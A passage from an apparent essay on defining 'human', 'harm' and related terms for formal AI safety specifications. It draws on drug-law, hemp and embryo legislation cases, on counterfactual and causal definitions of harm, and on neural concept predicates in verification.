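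The reply goes further with "human". Kripke treats words for species like "gold", so pointing at people would pick out the species they belong to, whatever its members look like. "Human" would then apply to the technician who has fainted, the one in an insulated suit, and perhaps Waismann's man one span tall, if he turned out to have human ancestors.

But a safety specification sometimes needs a different answer from the biologist's. A dish of cultured skin cells contains human DNA, but nobody wants the planner to treat it as a person. A visitor who had evolved on another planet and could talk, suffer and make plans would not belong to our species, but many people would still want the robot arm to stop before it crushed him. In both cases the biological facts are clear, and the remaining question is moral. Biology also doesn't settle whether the technician's wired artificial hand is part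 of her, although she is clearly human.

"Harm" is the least promising of the three. Putnam pointed out that cases of tuberculosis have a common cause, but that other diseases have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms, and a case then counts as the disease if it has the symptoms. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) treats medical categories such as multiple sclerosis and schizophrenia as possible natural kinds, so an engineer might be able to define some harms by pointing at cases. But a burn, a poisoning, a lost job and a public humiliation have no hidden structure in common. If "harm" applies to all of them, that is because of what they mean for the people who suffer them. A few moral realists, including Richard Boyd, have argued that moral words refer in much the same way as natural kind terms, and on their view "harm" might have a boundary for researchers to discover,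 though most philosophers would not expect to find one by examining samples.

People can discover that something is harmful without settling what counts as harm. Workers breathed in asbestos for decades before doctors established that it caused cancer, and it was harming them all that time. The doctors had discovered a cause of cancer, which everyone already agreed was a harm. A toxicologist could likewise establish that a vapour in the laboratory gives the technician a headache for an hour, and could trace the effect to a particular receptor in her nerves. The engineer would still have to decide whether to count the headache as a harm.

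## How have legal definitions of "controlled substance" and "embryo" met unforeseen cases?

Drug laws are a good test of how well a written definition works in new cases, because people with money at stake have spent decades searching these laws for gaps, much as the laboratory's planner would search its formulas. Scientists have also produced new cases for definitions of the human embryo, mostly without trying to evade anything.

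### Lists and families of molecules

The simplest definition of a controlled substance is a list of named molecules, like the one behind the laboratory's predicate Controlled. Two competent chemists will nearly always agree on whether a sample is on the list, but the list misses new molecules until someone adds them. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the British government added nearly 500 drugs to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, and producers altered each compound to take it outside the law. In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), England's Court of Appeal called the process of adding substances cumbersome and noted that it encouraged producers to keep changing their drugs.

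The United States has tried defining a whole family of molecules by structure. On 6 February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued a temporary order covering substances related to fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the control permanent on 16 July 2025. A substance belongs to the family if one or more of five kinds of modification would turn fentanyl into it. One kind replaces a side group called propionyl with any other group of the same chemical type. The Attorney General may publish a list of members, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled whether or not it is listed.

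This definition covers molecules that nobody has made, and a computer could apply it to a structural formula. So a rule can settle cases its drafters never individually considered, provided the new cases differ in ways they anticipated. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the family contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. The definition may still wrongly include inactive substances, and it misses dangerous opioids chemically unrelated to fentanyl.

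The Act also applies to any material containing "any quantity" of such a substance. The laboratory's formula, which was true of a flask with one stray molecule, is therefore close to the real law, though it looked like an engineer's mistake.

### "Substantially similar"

An older American statute, the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, relies on resemblance. Its definition of an analogue has three clauses, which the Supreme Court quotes in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), an opinion available on FindLaw:

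- the substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in schedule I or II, the two most restricted lists
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, the effect of such a drug
- a particular person claims or intends that it will have such an effect

Courts treat an analogue as a schedule I drug if somebody intends it for human consumption. In *McFadden*, the government accepted that it had to prove that the substance had a similar structure, and either that it had a similar effect or that somebody claimed or intended that it would.

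Stephen McFadden supplied white powders known as "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", borrowing the phrase from the statute. A jury convicted him on nine counts. In June 2015 the Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment upholding the convictions, because the trial judge had not fully explained to the jury what McFadden had to know to be guilty. Prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the law controlled his powders or that he knew the features that made them analogues of controlled substances. The Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether the error was harmless.

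Four years after the investigation began, the courts had clarified what a seller must know but not how similar two molecules have to be. The Court rejected McFadden's vagueness complaint, partly because requiring knowledge reduces the problem. That is reasonable in criminal law, which is concerned with fairness to the accused, but it doesn't help an engineer compute whether a new molecule is an analogue, because the statute provides no measure of similarity. The analogue test fills gaps in the list of controlled substances, but it creates cases that nobody can be sure about until a jury decides them.

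### Defining a drug by its effect

Britain went further and dropped chemical structure from the definition. Under section 2 of the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, a substance is psychoactive if it affects a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. A producer therefore can't escape the definition by changing a molecule's structure unless the change also removes the psychoactive effect. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, ordinary food, medicines and drugs that other legislation already controls.

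The definition caused difficulty before it came into force in May 2016. "Poppers" are liquids called alkyl nitrites, which people inhale for a short rush and to relax their muscles during sex. In February 2016 ministers asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) whether poppers were psychoactive. The council replied on 16 March that poppers widen blood vessels and that the rush is an indirect result of the extra blood flow. It interpreted "psychoactive" as requiring a direct action on the brain, and concluded that the Act did not cover poppers, so they needed no exemption.

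But the wording doesn't distinguish direct from indirect effects. In a 2018 case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count. The ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) accepts that poppers therefore fall under the Act, and explains that this left it unclear whether selling them was lawful. The Home Secretary asked for advice on an exemption in 2020, and the ACMD recommended one in 2024, eight years after it first considered the question.

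People had used poppers recreationally for decades, so the drug itself was hardly unforeseen. The gap concerned the difference between direct and indirect effects on the brain, which had seldom mattered outside pharmacology, much like the missing rule about how high to throw the ball in tennis. The council's distinction may also be unstable. Its 2024 report notes that nitric oxide, which alkyl nitrites release, also carries signals in the brain, so poppers might act directly.

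The exemption for medicines caused a separate dispute over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Dentists use it as an anaesthetic, caterers use it to whip cream, and other people inhale it from balloons. Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reports that judges in Southwark and Taunton ruled in August 2017 that it was a medicinal product, and defendants went free. On 1 November the Court of Appeal rejected the same argument in *Chapman*, where police or security staff had caught four people with canisters made for catering. The judges held that the gas can be a medicine when somebody supplies it for medical use but not when somebody supplies it for fun. (In 2023 the government put nitrous oxide on the 1971 list after all.)

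The ruling is sensible, but the laboratory's predicate could not express it, because Controlled(v) depends only on contents(v, m). Two canisters with identical contents can differ in legal status because their owners intend different uses.

### Three new molecules

The designs are easier to compare on the same cases. Suppose the planner invents three compounds. Compound A is a strong opioid that differs from fentanyl only in the side group mentioned above. Compound B has a different side group in the same place but no effect on people. Compound C is a strong opioid that doesn't resemble any listed drug in structure. Assume somebody intends to sell A and C as drugs and nobody wants to sell B.

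| Definition | Compound A | Compound B | Compound C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of named molecules | missed | correctly left out | missed |
| Fentanyl family | covered | wrongly covered | missed |
| "Substantially similar" | probably covered, if a jury agrees | correctly left out | probably missed |
| Effect on the mind | covered | correctly left out | covered |

The British definition by effect makes no errors in the table, but it needs the most information. A verifier can check a compound against a list or a structural family from its formula. To apply the definition by effect, it would have to predict what the compound does to a person before anybody had taken it, so the proof would rely on the pharmacology in the world model.

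False alarms also do different amounts of harm in the two settings. A drug law that wrongly covers compound B may send a chemist to prison, whereas a safety specification that wrongly covers it only prevents an experiment. An engineer can therefore use a broader definition than a legislator can, and could forbid any compound that meets at least one of the four. The lost experiments would still add up in a laboratory trying to develop better painkillers.

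### A threshold for hemp

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*. When Congress legalised hemp in 2018, it separated the two with a single number. Written as a predicate, the definition was roughly this:

Hemp(x): x is the cannabis plant or something derived from it, and delta-9 THC makes up at most 0.3 percent of x's dry weight

Delta-9 THC is the main intoxicant in marijuana, and any competent laboratory can measure it. It was a more precise variable than most of those in the automated laboratory's world model, but the definition still let through several kinds of intoxicating product.

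Delta-8 THC has the same atoms as delta-9 THC, but one double bond is in a different place. The plant contains little of it, so manufacturers usually make it from cannabidiol (CBD), a compound in hemp that is not intoxicating. Delta-8 THC has similar effects to delta-9 but did not count towards the threshold. THCA, an acid in the plant, did not count either, so flowers rich in THCA could qualify as hemp even though the heat of smoking turns THCA into THC.

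Even delta-9 THC could fall outside the definition, because the limit was 0.3% of a product's weight, which made more sense for a plant than for a sweet. A 1-gram dried flower could contain at most 3 milligrams, but a 5-gram gummy could contain 15 milligrams, three times as much as the 5-milligram gummies sold at some American petrol stations.

The Ninth Circuit considered the legality of delta-8 THC in a trademark case, *AK Futures LLC v. Boyd Street Distro, LLC* (2022). AK Futures, which sold delta-8 vaping products under the brand name "Cake", sued a wholesaler for selling counterfeits. The wholesaler replied that the genuine products were illegal, so nobody could own a trademark for them. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the statute covered "all derivatives" of the plant and that its only test was the concentration of delta-9 THC. They said that if Congress had created a loophole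 by accident, Congress would have to fix it. The ruling was preliminary and relied on AK Futures's own uncontradicted statement about what its products contained.

Compounds that the plant doesn't produce at all were more contentious. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) describes a dispute over one of these, THC acetate ester. The DEA maintained that it was still a controlled drug, but another federal appeals court held that it was hemp.

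Congress revised the definition on 12 November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025) quotes the Senate Appropriations Committee's aim of stopping the unregulated sale of intoxicating hemp products. The new threshold is still 0.3 percent, but it applies to all forms of THC together, including THCA. The definition also excludes:

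- products with cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC and CBD) that the plant can't produce naturally
- products with cannabinoids that the plant can produce but that somebody made outside it
- finished products with more than 0.4 milligrams per container of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects

A 5-milligram gummy exceeds the last limit more than twelve times over.

Congress had planned for the whole definition to take effect on 12 November 2026, but in September it postponed most of it by a month. Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant can't produce began on the original date (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). The rest takes effect on 11 December, according to Reed (2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*), eight years after the original definition.

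The new definition of hemp has brought its own uncertainties, because someone has to decide which cannabinoids the plant can produce, which have effects similar to those of THC, and what counts as a container. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 90 days to publish lists of the cannabinoids and to clarify "container". The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* notes that the lists had not appeared by 28 September 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. The limit per container also excludes some CBD products with only traces of THC, and in December 2025 President Trump directed officials to work with Congress on changing it.

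The hemp case involved a loophole that more careful drafters could have avoided, rather than open texture. Chemists had known about delta-8 THC for decades before 2018, and the definition classified it clearly, as the Ninth Circuit found, though probably not in the way its drafters wanted. Reed quotes a campaigner against legalisation who blames a "drafting error", which seems about right. The problem is closer to the one with the laboratory's intake limits, since delta-9 THC was a good proxy for intoxication only until people had a reason to look for other intoxicants.

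### An embryo without fertilisation

Careful drafting would have helped less with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act requires a licence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body, and prohibits keeping one for more than about 14 days. It originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", with fertilisation complete when a two-cell zygote appeared. The definition also included an egg in the process of fertilisation.

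In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned by cell nuclear replacement, which means replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with that of a body cell and stimulating the egg to divide. With human cells, the result might develop like any other embryo, but no sperm would have fertilised the egg. The Act's 14-day limit had the same weakness, because it ran from when someone mixed the egg and sperm.

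Parliament had foreseen a similar cloning technique, and the Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. Dolly's makers had instead replaced the nucleus of an egg, which that clause did not cover.

Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, asked the High Court to declare that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made by cell nuclear replacement. On 15 November 2001 the judge agreed. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency statute making it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002, and in March 2003 five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously held that the Act covered these embryos.

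Lord Bingham gave the leading opinion in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). He reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body, however they were created, and had mentioned fertilisation because in 1990 everyone assumed that embryos were created that way. He read the phrase about fertilisation as concerning the point at which an embryo began to count as one. He compared the Act to a law about dogs, which judges could not extend to cats but could apply to animals that people had come to regard as dogs since Parliament passed it.

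This dispute is probably the closest of these to what Waismann had in mind. As with "mother", features that had always occurred together no longer did. But one could object that the statute's wording settled the case, since without fertilisation there was no embryo in the legal sense. On this view, the open question was whether to follow the wording or its purpose. The Lords followed the purpose, while the Ninth Circuit followed the wording despite an unwelcome result for delta-8 THC.

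A verifier, like the Ninth Circuit, applies a definition as written. Given the 1990 definition of "embryo" as a formula, it would have proved that a cloned human embryo needed no licence. That result would still have been wrong, even though the definition used an exact criterion, the two-cell zygote.

In 2008, Parliament changed the definition of an embryo to "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing fertilisation or any other process that can result in an embryo. The 14 days now start when the process of creating the embryo begins. The new definition closes the gap that Dolly exposed, mostly by leaving the word "embryo" undefined.

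### Models of embryos

Scientists have since learned to make embryo-like structures from stem cells, without an egg. They call these structures stem-cell-based embryo models. In 2021 two teams reported making human "blastoids", balls of cells that resemble an embryo about five days after fertilisation. In 2023 researchers in Israel described a more complete model that resembled an embryo of about 14 days. Nobody has shown that a human model could develop into a baby. Scientists use the models to avoid experimenting on embryos, so they have a reason to want models that are as similar to embryos as possible without being embryos.

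British regulators have treated embryo models as falling outside the 1990 Act. The amended definition sets no threshold for how closely a model must resemble an embryo before it counts as "a live human embryo", so a more complete model could reopen the question. Scientists and ethicists in Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the models in July 2024.

Australian law has a broader definition, which covers any process that starts organised development of a human entity with the potential to reach the stage when the primitive streak appears. (The primitive streak is a line of cells that forms at around 14 days and marks the future axis of the body.) In 2021 Australia's licensing committee for embryo research decided that blastoids made by a team in Melbourne were embryos under that definition. Legislators had thus anticipated the absence of fertilisation, but the predicate they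 used to cover such cases is difficult to check, because the direct way to find out whether a blastoid has the potential to reach that stage is to let it grow, which the law restricts.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research's 2021 guidelines distinguished "integrated" embryo models, which represent the whole embryo, from "non-integrated" ones, which represent part of it, and required stricter review for integrated models. The society dropped the distinction in 2025. Its revised guidelines require oversight, a scientific justification and a defined endpoint for every three-dimensional model. They also prohibit placing a human model in the womb of a person or an animal, or growing one to the point where it might be able to survive.

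Most of these rules apply whether or not a model counts as an embryo. An engineer could sometimes avoid defining "human" in a rule the same way, by requiring the robot arm to stop before it presses hard on anything warm. The arm would also stop for incubators, which would slow the work. This approach reduces the number of difficult words in a specification but doesn't remove them all. The stem-cell guidelines still depend on the point at which a model might be able to survive, which nobody yet knows.

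## Can "harm" be defined in a causal model?

The laboratory's predicate Harm is a condition on one state at a time, such as a force above 150 newtons. But whether someone has been harmed often depends on how the state came about. Suppose a patient takes a drug and dies. The drug killed her if she would have recovered without it, but only failed to save her if she would have died anyway. The final state is the same in both cases. Two research groups have therefore defined harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Their definitions give exact answers for a given causal model, but reasonable people disagree about choices made in building the model, and some of those choices reverse the answer.

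### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80 percent and kills the rest. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover, but most doctors would prefer A because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

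A structural causal model can express the difference. It is a list of variables with an equation for each, which fixes the variable's value from the values of its causes. Causes that lie outside the model have probabilities instead of equations. In this example the outside causes are three traits, which occur independently of one another:

- 50 percent of patients are robust
- 40 percent are resistant to treatment A
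- 20 percent are allergic to treatment B

The equation for recovery then has three cases. Untreated patients recover if they are robust. Patients on A recover if they are robust or not resistant to A. Patients on B recover if they are not allergic to B. Solving the equation again with the same traits but a different treatment shows what would have happened to a particular patient.

Of 100 patients on treatment A, 20 die. All of them are resistant and not robust, so they would have died untreated. Of 100 patients on treatment B, 20 also die, but 10 of these are robust, so the treatment kills 10 patients who would have recovered without it.

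### Two definitions

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which in this case is to give no treatment. If someone takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

harm(a, y) = Σ P(Y₀ = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Y₀ is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and the sum runs over its possible values y*. U is the person's utility, which measures how good an outcome is for her. In the full formula, U can also depend on the action and the circumstances. Because of the maximum with 0, only cases in which the default would have been better add to the total. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies on it and would have recovered untreated. This probability is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

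Benefit has a matching formula, and expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Treatment A saves 30 patients in 100 and kills none, while B saves 40 and kills 10, so each saves a net 30. A system that maximises recovery is indifferent between them, but one that maximises utility U minus λ × harm will choose A for any λ above zero.

Richens and colleagues prove that repairs such as giving deaths after treatment B a worse score can't work in general. Under mild assumptions, any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the odds of the outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if some alternative does at least as much good with less harm. Retraining on the new odds doesn't help. Counting harm directly can also reduce it while giving up little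 benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An event x that leads to outcome o harms her if there are an alternative event x′ and an outcome o′ such that:

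- H1: u(o) < d
- H2: x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

They call the harm strict if u(o) ≤ u(o″) also holds, where o″ is the outcome x′ would in fact have led to (condition H3). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) adopts a definition of this type.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because the test for causation in H2 permits holding other variables at their actual values. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost his money even without Alice, so if we only compare what happened with what would have happened without her, we find no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him, and on that comparison Alice's theft makes him worse off. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by counting only effects along selected causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that this gives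 whoever selects the paths too much freedom.

Richens and colleagues illustrate a drawback of their own test with the case of a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the test implies that the officer harmed the soldier by doing nothing, though most people would probably blame only the sniper who shot him.

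### Changing the default

The two definitions give different results even for the treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare an action with every alternative in the model, including the other treatment. The table shows how many patients in 100 each action harms under each definition, given the traits above.

| Comparison | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: no treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
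| Default action: treatment A | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Default action: treatment B | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Beckers and colleagues, with recovery as the default utility | 46 | 16 | 16 |

Treatment A seemed harmless, but it harms 16 patients when B is the standard of comparison, because 16 of the 20 who die on A would have survived on B. Richens and colleagues consider this the wrong way to describe a medicine, since doctors would ordinarily call A less effective for those patients, not harmful. The result in the last row depends just as much on the default utility. If the default were the utility of death, perhaps because nobody expected to survive the disease, H1 would fail and none of the three actions would harm anyone.

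Both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues point out that a diner who leaves no tip arguably harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues compare harm to the effectiveness of a treatment, which also has no meaning without a specified comparison.

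A safety specification must state in writing, and in advance, which default an AI system's behavior is compared with to decide whether it caused harm. If the default is doing nothing, a dangerous failure to act may not count as harm. Suppose the laboratory's planner controls the ventilation, and the fans stop unless it sends a signal every hour. It sends no signal, and a technician falls ill from the fumes. The planner has harmed her if the default is to keep the fans running, but not if the default is to send no signals.

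### Changing the variables

Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a stationary vehicle in its path. The car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, but hitting the vehicle would have injured him more. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

The manufacturer's model gives the car two options, to do nothing or to hit the fence. With a default utility of 1, hitting the fence harms Bob but does not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob thinks the car should have alerted him, and that he could then have steered round the obstacle. His model adds the option of alerting him, and in that model the car strictly harmed him. The result of Richens and colleagues' formula also changes, giving a harm of 0 if the default is to do nothing and 0.5 if it is to alert Bob, assuming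 he could have steered round the obstacle.

Some of this disagreement is factual, since a test track might show whether drivers can react in time. But someone still has to decide which options belong in the model. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. Whether the rescuer harmed her depends partly on whether the model includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact, and they do not expect any single model to be the correct one. The problem may be worse for a planner that chooses among thousands of actions, because in almost any accident, some alternative would have left the victim better off.

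The hidden traits are a further choice, and trials can't fully check it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, set out the limits on what can be inferred from randomised data. Applied to either treatment, the limits are

max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) ≤ probability of harm ≤ min(0.5, 0.2)

where 0.5 is the recovery rate without treatment, 0.8 the rate with it and 0.2 the death rate with it. So each treatment might harm anywhere from none to 20 of every 100 patients. The figure of 10 for treatment B assumes that allergic patients are as likely to be robust as anyone else. If all of them were robust, it would be 20, and if none were, it would be 0. No trial can give the same patient both the drug and no drug, so the recovery rates would look the same in each case.

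Watson and Beckers also consider models in which the outcome is partly random even given all its causes. If treatment and recovery are the only variables and there are no hidden traits, the probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments. Treatment A then harms 10 patients in 100, though its recovery rate hasn't changed.

### Changing the utilities and the people

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use an invented tuberculosis example to show how much depends on the utilities. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure).

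| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop highly resistant TB (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant TB (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) |

If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the strong antibiotics have the highest expected utility and giving no treatment has the lowest. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both scales preserve the ranking of outcomes, and they differ mostly in how bad it is to live with TB.

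Sawant and Stensrud mainly criticize counting how many patients would have done better on another option. In one example, judging by how patients' outcomes rank, at least half would do as well or better by switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and at least half would gain by switching from strong to weak antibiotics. Yet at least two-thirds would be better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that always switched to the less harmful option could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment. A fixed default avoids this cycle because Richens and colleagues' formula then gives each option a single number, but choosing the right default matters more.

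Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard. This definition never produces a circle and doesn't require guesses about hidden traits. But it loses the distinction that motivated the other definitions, because treatments A and B have the same expected utility.

The formulas also take as given whose utility counts. Beckers and colleagues normally use the utility of the person affected, but they allow exceptions, such as using a parent's view of whether refusing a child ice cream makes the child worse off. They do not define a person. Suppose the robot arm crushes the visitor from another planet. The arm has harmed him badly if the engineers gave a utility function to every being that can suffer, but it has harmed nobody if they gave utility functions only to humans. Whether an hour's headache is harm likewise depends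 on U, which somebody still has to specify.

### Should harm count for more than benefit?

Even after people agree on the model, they may disagree about what to do with the result. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider someone who must play the game with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer. If the six-chamber gun is the status quo and the two spins are independent, then in 42 games, on average, switching guns would save the player 6 times, kill him 5 times and make no difference the other 31 times. If a life saved counts for half as much as a life lost, the score for switching is (3 − 5)/42, or −1/21, so the rule favours the deadlier gun. Richens and colleagues' penalty gives the same result when λ is 1.

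Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to treat each gun's survival probability as the outcome, which makes the score for switching positive. But they don't apply it to their example of two snakebite antidotes. One antidote fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the seventh with an unrelated condition, so the probabilities match those of the guns. Here they keep the original calculation, which favours the old antidote, because the people a switch would kill have lasting differences from the people it would save. The verdict therefore depends on whether the model treats the chance of death as a feature of the event or of the person.

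Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving harm extra weight. They prove that such preferences are consistent if people rank outcomes together with the alternatives that would have occurred, rather than the actual outcomes alone. They also apply the roulette numbers to a bail hearing. Suppose cash bail would prevent a new arrest in 14 percent of cases and cause a new arrest in 12 percent. A judge might reasonably release people without it because she thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it.

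The proof answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves the moral question open. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) observes that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactual harm generally let more people die than policies based on expected outcomes. A more recent definition includes both counterfactual harm and average outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's harm rate as the share of people who do worse under it than under an alternative with a lower average. The seven-chamber gun has a harm rate of 5/42, or about 12 percent, but people still have to decide how much weight to give that rate.

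### Young's proof that harm can't be fully specified

These disputes suggest that no definition of harm will satisfy everyone. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) makes the stronger claim that information theory rules out a complete specification of harm whenever the standard for harm lies outside the system.

Let O be the true classification of every state as harmful or harmless. Its entropy, H(O), measures in bits the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen state is harmful. If half the states are harmful and there is no other clue, the entropy is 1 bit. Let I be the information in the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) is the part of the uncertainty that the specification removes, so a complete specification would make I(O; I) equal to H(O).

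1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A complete specification would determine O fully, so that I(O; I) = H(O).
3. These statements contradict each other, so I(O; I) < H(O) for every specification.

The inference is valid, but the first step already contains the conclusion. If O contains information that the specification lacks, some uncertainty about O remains after reading the specification, which is what I(O; I) < H(O) means. Step 1 relies on O being external to show that O contains such information, but being external is not enough. For example, legislators write the official list of controlled substances outside the laboratory, but an engineer can copy the whole list into the specification. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about its territory, but a specification of harm needs only one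 fact about each state, whether it is harmful.

Young's supporting argument starts from the many meanings of "harm", which may include injury, distress and financial loss. Young calls the spread of these meanings semantic entropy, and argues that it makes H(O) greater than zero and that every specification therefore falls short. But entropy above zero doesn't imply that a specification must fall short. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and someone who writes down every result captures all of it. Young presents this argument as support for a conjecture, and acknowledges that critics could challenge the assumptions behind the main proof.

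No predicate can separate a harmful event from a harmless one if the model gives both the same state, as with the deafening noise. But an engineer can fix that by adding a variable that distinguishes them. To prove the stronger claim that harm is impossible to specify, Young would have to show that such pairs remain whatever variables anyone adds. Neither Young's claim nor Waismann's claim about empirical concepts has a proof of this kind.

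The two conclusions sound alike, but Young assumes that every state is already either harmful or harmless, and that specifications fail to capture all of these facts. Waismann holds that some cases have no answer until people decide on one. If the robot arm crushes the technician's wired artificial hand, Young's account implies that the specification may misclassify the result. On Waismann's account, there may be no correct classification yet, and asking more people would only show that they were unsure what to say.

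Semantic entropy comes closer to Waismann's idea because it allows a word to have several meanings. However, calculating it requires a list of the possible meanings and a probability for each, and open texture concerns distinctions that nobody has thought to list. Young suggests estimating H(O) from people's disagreement over a set of cases, such as 1,000 decisions about which patients to treat first. If their labels had an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system's predictions shared 0.4 bits of information with them, the gap would be 0.4 bits. The gap would be a useful measure of how well the system handled familiar kinds of contested cases, but it would not cover cases missing from the set.

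## How can a predicate be tied to variables that a machine has learned?

Every formula for harm so far has used variables that somebody named. A world model that a machine learns from data has no variable labelled "human". It might describe each moment in the laboratory with 4,000 numbers, none of which stands for a person, a flask or a temperature on its own. An engineer can't define Human(b) by height and warmth if the model has no height(b) or warmth(b). She has to find the patterns among the 4,000 numbers that occur when a human is present, and the reliability of the proof will depend on how well the patterns she chooses match the presence of a human.

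A designer could train a network to recognise each concept, then use logic to define the predicate in terms of those concepts. Or she could use sentences of ordinary language as the variables, so that each variable has a label from the start but gets its meaning through training. With either method, a variable can fit all the evidence and still not mean what its name suggests.

### Logic above, networks below

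The first method uses neural predicates, which Dalrymple, Skalse and co-authors rely on at the fourth level of their scale of specifications. An early example is the neuro-symbolic concept learner of 2019, which learned words such as "red" and "cube" from pictures paired with questions and answers. To count the red cubes in a picture, a short program picked out the red objects and then counted the cubes among them. Neural networks decided which objects were red and which were cubes. Nobody had labelled any object as red, and the networks improved only through corrections after wrong answers.

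Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the general design with a self-driving car. A network called a concept extractor takes an image from the dashboard camera and returns a probability for each concept, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". A logical layer then applies a rule, for example that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. In the most common version, the calculation is:

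P(action | image) = Σ P(concepts | image), summed over the combinations of concepts for which the rule requires that action

Suppose the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats them as independent. The probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability that the car should stop is 0.92.

During training, people usually supply only the right action for each image, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. The training algorithm adjusts the extractor until the right actions become probable, without comparing the concepts themselves with anything.

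### How errors get into a proof

Engineers can also use a trained concept extractor in a specification. Suppose they want to verify that a driving network D always stops for pedestrians. They take a network N that recognises pedestrians, perhaps from another company, and translate both networks into logical formulas. A solver then looks for an image for which N returns true and D does not stop. D passes if the solver proves that no such image exists. But an image of a pedestrian whom N misses can't be a counterexample, so D can pass even if it wouldn't stop for that pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues point out that incorrect concepts therefore change the meaning of the property that the engineers verify.

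In the automated laboratory, the risk has two parts:

P(a human is harmed) = P(a human whom N recognises is harmed) + P(a human whom N misses is harmed)

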